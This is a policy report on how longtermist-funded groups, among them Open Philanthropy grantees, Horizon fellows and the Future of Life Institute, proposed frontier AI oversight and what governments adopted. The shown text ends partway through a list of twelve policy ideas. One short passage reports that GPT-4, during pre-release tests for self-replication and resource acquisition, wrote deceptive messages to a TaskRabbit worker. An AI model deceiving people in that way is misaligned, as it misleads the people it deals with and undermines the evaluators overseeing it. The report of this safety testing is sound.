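# Frontier AI oversight proposals from longtermist-funded policy groups and what governments adopted

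## The funders, the five proposals and how influence can be tested

Frontier AI oversight is the set of rules and institutions governments use to monitor the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, called frontier models. Since 2019, several policy groups have proposed forms of oversight. Much of their funding comes from a small circle of donors who want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that could kill much or all of humanity. Five proposals recur: licensing developers, setting thresholds of computing power, testing models before release, reporting incidents, and creating government institutes to study the models. Governments adopted versions of some of these in a US executive order and a new British institute in 2023, in the EU AI Act, and later in US state laws. It is harder to establish whether the groups caused this, because companies, academics and officials wanted some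 of the same things.

### Longtermism and effective altruism

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that if future people matter as much as present ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then human extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of those alive at the time. This is why they are interested in engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI.

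Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Many adherents later joined AI companies, some believing that advanced AI might destroy humanity unless people found a way to make it follow human instructions and values.

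The movement is broader than longtermism, and its best-known foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded both longtermist and other work. When it appointed a second chief executive, it explained that its longtermist staff judged a grant roughly by how much it "raises the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future". The other half of the organization counted gains in health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the same announcement that some key premises of the longtermist work might not become clear for decades, so staff had to track intermediate results. A new law or government office is among the most visible intermediate results such giving can produce, so there is reason for caution when a donor or grantee takes credit for one.

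The vocabulary has also shifted. The forum post *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* notes that Open Philanthropy renamed a "longtermism" team after global catastrophic risks (GCRs), and guesses that worries about public relations motivated such changes. Another reason to use the broader term is that it covers donors who want to prevent an AI catastrophe purely for the sake of people alive today. In this report, a longtermist funder is a donor or foundation that gives to AI policy mainly to reduce existential or global catastrophic risk, whichever term it uses. A longtermist-funded group is an organization that receives substantial money from such a funder, whether or not its staff share the funder's views.

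### The main funders

Open Philanthropy is the largest funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped the couple give away over $4 billion, on causes including malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animals. It has funded AI safety since 2015, and the vast majority of its AI work still aims at catastrophic risk, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding at $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. Both figures are one author's best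 guesses from public information and cover technical research as well as policy.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives on a smaller scale. He reported $51 million in grants for 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. One of his channels is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications, outside assessors recommend grants, and the donors pay. Its 2026 main round came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate, and Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. Recipients included the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the model-testing organization METR, all of which work on assessing or governing advanced AI.

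The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is both a funder and an advocate. Most of its wealth comes from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million, and Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, drew wide attention to it. The amount of cash FLI obtained is less certain, because selling a thinly traded token lowers its price. TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, a summary of a report in The Block, puts it at roughly $500 million and says Buterin had expected $10 million to $25 million. FLI spent about $17 million in 2024. For 2025, its *Finances* lists $46.2 million in spending, including $26.7 million in grants to charities.

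The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lasted less than nine months. At its launch in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could deploy up to $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI. After the exchange collapsed, the fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. The team resigned before the main burst of AI policy proposals in 2023, so the fund's direct part in those proposals was probably small, but the damage to other donors' reputations lasted longer.

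### What a grant shows about the group that receives it

Money from a longtermist funder is stronger evidence of the funder's aims than of the grantee's. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico for its 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the foundation's AI policy grantees included "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Levine had an obvious interest in saying so, and the actions of grantees and donors are better evidence.

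A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, noted in the forum discussion of the statement by Beckstead and colleagues that the institute had often publicly criticized Open Philanthropy, even though the foundation was by far its largest funder. In its 2026 round, SFF gave $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group concerned with marriage and family life. Donors and recipients can also disagree after the gift. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions, and in March 2026 he publicly described his differences with the institute. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports his view that the donation did not endorse all of FLI's policy positions.

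Financial ties did not produce agreement on licensing either. Moskovitz invested early in the AI company Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance, sat on its board. In 2023 Muehlhauser included a licence for frontier models in a personal list of twelve ideas for US policy. That June, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

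The money still matters, because donors choose whom to fund. Open Philanthropy helped to set up the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Politico found a foundation document, last updated in August 2022, which said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon denies screening for such beliefs. A donor who selects for beliefs can affect policy without changing anyone's mind, by paying people who already hold a view to work on it full time.

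### The five proposals

The proposals differ most in what they let a government do to a developer that does not cooperate. They appear here in order of how much power they give the government, starting with the most.

Under licensing, nobody may train or release a certain kind of model without a government's prior permission. Drug approval works similarly. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The applicant bears the burden of proof, and the state can stop a product by withholding consent. The stage at which a licence is required matters a great deal. Muehlhauser's list would require one licence to develop a frontier model and another to assemble a large cluster of advanced chips, so control would begin well before there was a product to inspect.

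Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. As a legal duty, it resembles the American system for car safety, in which manufacturers must certify that a new car meets federal standards but do not need government approval before selling it. How much power this gives the state depends on who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result. Muehlhauser wanted an independent auditor to do some of the evaluation. A rule that lets a developer test its own model and release it whatever the result still counts as pre-deployment evaluation, but it is a much lighter obligation.

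Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about serious harms or near misses involving an AI system. The usual model is aviation, which Muehlhauser cites along with the rules for reporting data breaches. Pilots and airlines report close calls as well as crashes, so investigators can spot a recurring fault before it kills anyone. Under Muehlhauser's proposal, many AI reports would stay confidential inside a regulatory body. Reporting gives the state information only after something has gone wrong, and the state needs other powers to act on it.

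A safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models, studies their risks and can warn about them, but it usually has no power to block a release. It needs developers' consent to test their models unless another law requires them to hand the models over. Of the five proposals, only the safety institute is missing from Muehlhauser's list.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule, much as US banking law applies stricter supervision to banks above a certain size. The threshold gives the state no power by itself. Any power comes from the rule, which may require a licence, a test or only a form. But the number still matters, because it can determine whether a law covers two companies or fifty.

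### How to calculate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the standard type of large language model a simple approximation works well:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments in the training text, counted again each time the model reads them). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

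Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which places extra duties on its developer. The main threshold in the US executive order of October 2023 was 10^26 FLOP. The example model used nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the US one. With the same number of parameters, a developer would cross the EU threshold at about 4.1 trillion training tokens and the US threshold at about 41 trillion.

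Regulators like the measure because a developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. But it is only a stand-in for capability, since better methods can yield a stronger model from the same number of operations. The measure also leaves out the computing a model does after training, when it answers questions. For designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula should count only the parameters in use.

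### Four tests of influence

Uptake means that a proposal appears in an adopted law, order or institution. Showing influence requires further evidence, which four tests help to sort.

A proposal that influenced a government policy should predate it, but publication dates can mislead. Politico reported that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, emailed contacts a detailed licensing plan and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said the plan had already gone to about 40 congressional staffers. A historian relying on published papers would date that proposal too late or miss it. The ideas in an early proposal may also have come from someone else. Muehlhauser wrote that none of the twelve ideas on his list were original to him.

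A second check is to compare the wording. General phrases such as "safety testing" prove little, because many people would arrive at them independently. An unusual definition, a particular number or an odd list of exceptions is much better evidence. Muehlhauser suggested, as one example of a threshold, the amount of compute that $1 billion could then buy. The EU and US thresholds are set in numbers of operations, so they share the general idea of a compute threshold but not his wording. Even identical wording can come from a shared source, such as an academic paper that both the advocate and the official had read.

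Another test is whether a group had access to the people who wrote the text, through meetings, testimony, advisory posts or seconded staff. In 2023 three senators working on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow in their office, and so did Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a licensing plan. But access establishes only an opportunity to influence the text. One of the three fellows worked on biosecurity and, the senator's spokesperson said, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

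The hardest test to pass is that no other actor was asking for the same thing. Licensing has difficulty passing it because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also urged Congress to adopt licensing. If a senator hears the same request from a grantee and from the head of a leading AI company, the grantee's share of the credit is guesswork. Groups with the same backer are also not independent voices. Even the funders are less separate than they appear, since Tallinn sits on FLI's board and Moskovitz now gives through SFF.

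Passing all four tests is strong evidence that a proposal shaped the text, but not proof. Failing the fourth is weaker evidence against influence than it may seem, because a well-funded network can popularize an idea until companies and officials repeat it as their own. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Open Philanthropy's money would similarly draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from the harms of systems already in use. Influence over which problems lawmakers take up may leave no matching sentence in any bill, so researchers have to look for it in hearings, staffing and the order in which subjects reached the agenda.

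## Open Philanthropy's grantees in Washington, 2019 to 2024

Open Philanthropy began to spend heavily on AI policy in Washington before it had a concrete list of policy goals. Luke Muehlhauser, who led these grants, explained the reasoning in the foundation's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (December 2020). He wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but might also increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He was also unsure whether faster progress in AI would help or harm.

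Muehlhauser called the problem "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether a success would do good or harm. He illustrated it with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so its expected value is:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

The other has the same chance of success, but a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

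0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

The chance of a backfire halves the expected value. Campaigning for a particular law can backfire, so Open Philanthropy mostly funded research, scholarships, career advice and experts who could brief governments. In 2021 Muehlhauser similarly suggested that people who shared the foundation's concerns could spend years building credibility in public service, then act on good policy ideas once it was clearer what those were.

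Muehlhauser's example of what a foundation could achieve dates from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for the task force's experts, including Ash Carter, to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the Nunn-Lugar Act, which led to the dismantling of more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. But the foundations deserve only part of the credit. Muehlhauser quotes a later account by Carter and William Perry, who recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan.

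### The grants and what they paid for

The table lists the main grants to six groups from 2019 to about the end of 2024. It leaves out smaller grants and a $10 million gift to RAND in May 2023 for biosecurity. The amounts and purposes come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

| Group | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch a think tank on security and emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
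| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support, particularly for work on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | October 2020 | $0.12 million | AI and security projects | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.15 million over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
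| Technology Policy Fellowship, later run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service | January 2022 | $2.87 million | Training and placements for 15 fellows | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5.16 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4.03 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
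| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a China research centre | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
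| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | January 2024 | $3.01 million | Salaries and operating costs | Good Ventures |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2024 | $0.83 million | Salaries and operating costs | Good Ventures |

Two thirds of the roughly $153 million in the table went to CSET, all of it before 2023. CSET is a Georgetown University think tank that studies how new technologies affect national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that it made the first grant because it expected governments to face more decisions about AI and wanted them to have good advice. It also thought that officials respected Matheny and that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good.

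The foundation also worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, could bring on regulation that "could be premature and might be harmful". This makes it implausible that the foundation created CSET to obtain the licensing rules that some of its grantees supported in 2023. It did want CSET to supply people to government, since one of the goals on the grant page was to prepare staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, and that August the foundation committed another $38.92 million. CSET announced the increase as $42 million, the figure press reports usually repeat.

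By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Some of its most influential early work concerned computer chips. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, CSET researchers traced which countries make advanced chips and the machinery to produce them, and set out policy options. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea lead in key parts of this supply chain. Without regulating AI models, a government can limit a rival's access to computing power by restricting exports at those points with its allies' help. Export controls are not one of the five oversight proposals, but like a compute threshold, they rely on computing power being easier to observe and restrict than a model's capabilities.

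CNAS, a defence think tank, at first received money for narrow projects. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it $400,352 for outreach on technological risk led by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Danzig's CNAS report *Technology Roulette* had argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because it does not prevent accidents. In 2021 Open Philanthropy paid for a CNAS working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to keep states from miscalculating over military AI. The 2020 grant in the table supported the work of Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing advanced AI.

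RAND, a much older research organization, received most of its Open Philanthropy money after Matheny became its chief executive. Before that, the foundation had paid for a 2020 project by the RAND researcher Andrew Lohn on assurance, meaning strong evidence that an AI system will behave as intended. This was among the early policy grants closest to the later proposals for pre-deployment evaluation. The gifts from April 2023 onwards were much larger, and Matheny could spend them at his discretion. The first came six months before the October 2023 executive order, which RAND helped to draft, and the second came in the same month as the order. Their timing therefore deserves more attention than their share of the total suggests.

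The other two research groups produced little government policy before 2023. The Center for AI Safety did technical research and tried to attract people to the field. A $1.43 million grant from Open Philanthropy paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a technical workshop and competition prizes at a 2022 machine learning conference. The center became much better known in May 2023, when it organized a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. That October, Open Philanthropy gave it a final "exit grant" of $1.87 million to cover about a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, so the center's work after 2024 is weaker evidence of what the foundation wanted.

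The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which studies AI standards and compute governance, received some of its funding through Rethink Priorities, a research group that also works on animal welfare and global health. Open Philanthropy had earlier given Rethink Priorities $2.73 million over two years for research on AI governance. The grants made directly to the institute came too late to affect the 2023 executive order, though they may have influenced later state and federal policy. The largest was $11.5 million from Good Ventures in April 2025.

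### From CSET to the White House

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets the federal government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. The home institution typically keeps paying the person's salary and benefits, and the government may reimburse it. The law helps agencies fill posts they cannot easily hire for, but it also means that a policymaker may have an outside employer with its own donors.

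Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, working on technology and national security. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes the freedom of information request that made the records of the appointment public in April 2026.

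At the White House, Buchanan helped design the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China that the Biden administration first announced in October 2022. The Washington Examiner connects this work to Anthropic because Moskovitz, who invested in the company in early 2021, was also CSET's main funder. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls.

The documents support only part of this argument. The government reimbursed Georgetown, so taxpayers ultimately paid Buchanan's salary for the White House work. Open Philanthropy also shared the funding of his project at CSET with the Hewlett Foundation, which had given it $2 million in 2019. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first controls, so it is not evidence that the company asked for them. Many people who worried about China's military wanted such controls for reasons unrelated to the long-term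 future. The records do establish that the director of a think tank moved into government and then recruited a colleague, who went on to shape a major policy in a field the think tank had studied.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and noted that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so Buchanan's ties to CSET do not show that a donor dictated his views. This is consistent with the foundation's strategy in 2019 and 2020, when it chose people whose judgment it trusted, funded the institution where they worked, and did not need to give them instructions afterwards.

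### Horizon's fellowships

The idea for the Horizon fellowship also came from CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch the think tank, was recruiting staff in 2019 when he met technical experts who wanted to work on policy but had no experience of it. CSET found them risky to hire, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. He described this in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy agreed to host the project while he set up a separate organization, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which became independent in 2022.

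Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks on how policymaking works. They then talk to potential host offices, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for a placement of one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that higher pay would attract people who would not later accept a government salary. The aim was for fellows to stay in public service, so a placement could have effects long after the grant ended.

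Open Philanthropy invited the first applications for the fellowship in 2021. It sought people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies, and it expected fellows in Congress to take part in "drafting legislation". Ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. One of those two, an astrophysicist from the chipmaker NVIDIA, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and the other joined a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee.

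The biographies that Open Philanthropy published suggest that it favoured fellows with an interest in long-term risk but did not require them all to share its priorities. Three of the 15 had worked at research centres concerned with existential or other long-term risks, a far higher share than among technology specialists in general. But one fellow had studied algorithmic fairness and went to a project on equity in government technology. Another had been an organizer for Data for Black Lives, which in September 2023 helped to hold a briefing in Congress on how existing AI systems harm civil rights.

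In October 2023 Politico drew wide attention to the programme with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It found fellows working for four senators prominent in AI legislation, and current or former fellows at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and on the House Science Committee. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate meeting of AI executives and researchers that September.

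The fellows' contributions to particular bills are much less clear. Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the fellow in his office always worked under senior staff. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidizes chip manufacturing and research. These statements don't rule out influence on AI rules or provide evidence of it. The fellows' access is easy to establish, but showing that they influenced the wording of bills would require drafts and emails that nobody has published.

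Later evidence again points to export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites two profiles of fellows on Horizon's website. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had a fellow in his office, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

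By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. The charity adviser Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, interviewed current and former fellows for *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and found that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The programme has kept growing, and by July 2026 it had more than 100 fellows and alumni and was recruiting for 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

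### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on matters from which their backers might gain. He said that through Horizon's fellows, the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

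Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. The foundation's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that the grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or their grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner.

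The transfer makes personal profit a less likely motive, although it came after most of the events in dispute. Stretton's wider objection remains, because it applies to any funder with policy goals, whether or not the funder stands to make money. Open Philanthropy had said publicly that it wanted to influence how governments handle advanced AI. A fellow whose salary depends on such a donor might hesitate to oppose its views, even without being instructed to support them.

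In its defence, Horizon says it keeps donors away from the fellows' work. Zwetsloot told Politico that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. The host office and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship.

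This separation was less complete at first. Levine said that even before Horizon was independent, Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing fellows, training them or finding them posts. Yet in its 2021 call for applications, the foundation wrote that outside advisers would "help us review and evaluate applications", that it would pay some fellows directly, and that renewing a fellowship would need its agreement. Both accounts can be true if Zwetsloot's team ran the programme in the foundation's name, as he says it did. Even so, the call tied eligibility to one of the foundation's priorities.

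David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon seemed to be an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only appeared to be independent.

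Horizon publishes its fellows' names and placements, but the sources of its money are harder to trace. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico what share came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends gifts that the charity makes in its own name, so the filings do not show who provided the money. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far Horizon has reduced its dependence on its first funder.

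RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that RAND's guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", and CSET told Politico that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. RAND had also reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, which he took up in September 2023, and Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee". These rules can stop a donor from changing a report, but they have less effect on whom the donor chooses to fund. Open Philanthropy wrote that it gave to RAND partly because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it.

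In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several federal agencies about their use of the personnel act. He said there were reasonable concerns that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Cruz named Moskovitz and accused large AI companies of advancing an anti-competitive agenda from inside the administration. The appointment records published in 2026 show how one such arrangement worked, but the parts that the Washington Examiner reported contain no instruction from a donor or company to Buchanan.

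### Older fellowships and Schmidt's network

Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organizations had long paid for experts in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs a large fellowship programme, and TechCongress places technologists with lawmakers. Demand for such fellows was high before Horizon existed. According to Open Philanthropy, 100 congressional offices were interested in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019, and in 2020 TechCongress received seven offers for each fellow it selected. TechCongress placed 15 more technologists in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

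These figures support Zwetsloot's view that Congress lacks technical staff and accepts help from whoever offers it, but they do not settle whether there were conflicts of interest. Horizon's original funder had a particular theory about the dangers of AI and also supported think tanks advising the same lawmakers. A scientific society may also want things from Congress, such as research money, but its fellows work on a much wider range of subjects.

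The network of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is a closer comparison. His philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff. Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, discussed the case in *Playing Both Sides* (2022). The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Schmidt had extensive investments in AI companies and chaired a national commission that recommended large increases in government spending on AI. He therefore stood to gain financially more directly than Moskovitz, who had promised to give any profits away.

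Both networks spent little compared with technology companies' lobbying budgets. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023). The first year of Open Philanthropy's fellowship cost less than $3 million. However, the companies' lobbying covered many subjects besides AI. Lobbyists also have to persuade a congressional office from outside, while a fellow may help write its bills.

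## The proposals set out between March and July 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within four months, policy groups, academics and AI companies had published detailed plans for overseeing future models. They moved this fast partly because much of the work had begun before the release. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) thank the participants in two events held in February 2023, one of them a workshop on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's policy paper of 12 April, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), took its design for a national AI agency from a 2021 article by the economist Anton Korinek. It also pointed governments to a scheme for monitoring computing power that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several Anthropic employees had drafted in August 2022.

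GPT-4 increased the demand for such plans. Two years earlier, Muehlhauser had been unsure which policies would help. In April 2023 he wrote that much had changed and that many people were asking him for ideas. The same month, the US Commerce Department asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. It received about 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

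The release also gave advocates a concrete case to cite. Before the launch, ARC Evals, an outside testing team that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could spread copies of itself and acquire resources. The team concluded that it could not, but during the tests GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs.

### FLI's letter and policy paper

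On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all the key developers, and to be imposed by governments if the companies did not agree quickly. The letter did not define "powerful", so a company could not be certain whether the pause covered a model it was planning.

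During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check them. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard for criminal convictions, and none of the later documents set one as strict. FLI cited the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but those rule out only "unreasonable safety risk".

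The letter ended with a list of measures for governments, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter did not stop the training, and on 30 May the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause".

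The policy paper from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) turned the list of government measures into seven recommendations, covering auditing, computing power, national agencies, liability, model leaks, research funding and AI-generated content. FLI wanted developers to obtain certification from accredited outside auditors before deploying general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute, or systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Developers would have to show that they had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclose any remaining risks. FLI called this certification, but it would work much like a licence, with an accredited auditor deciding instead of a government office.

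The recommendation on computing power would apply earlier, before training. A developer would have to complete a comprehensive risk assessment to get access to large amounts of specialized computing power. To enforce this, governments would monitor data centres, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would also have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. FLI left the new agencies to decide how much computing power counts as large.

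As in Korinek's design, these agencies could also order impact assessments and act on the risks those assessments found. FLI added that they should require records of AI safety incidents. Its example, the arrest of an innocent person because of a facial recognition error, is a harm from existing systems and has little to do with frontier models. FLI also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be liable for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

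### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Muehlhauser published his list in April in a personal capacity, and wrote that the opinions were tentative and not Open Philanthropy's. He thought that the United States generally regulates too much, but that the possibility of human extinction justified an exception for AI. He listed the ideas in no particular order:

1. Control the export of frontier models, and restrict some forms of online access to them.
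2. Require security features on advanced chips, which could help to verify compliance or shut the chips down remotely.
3. Track advanced chips, and require a licence to assemble large clusters of them.
4. Track frontier models, and require a licence to develop one.
5. Require especially strict information security for frontier models, including during training.
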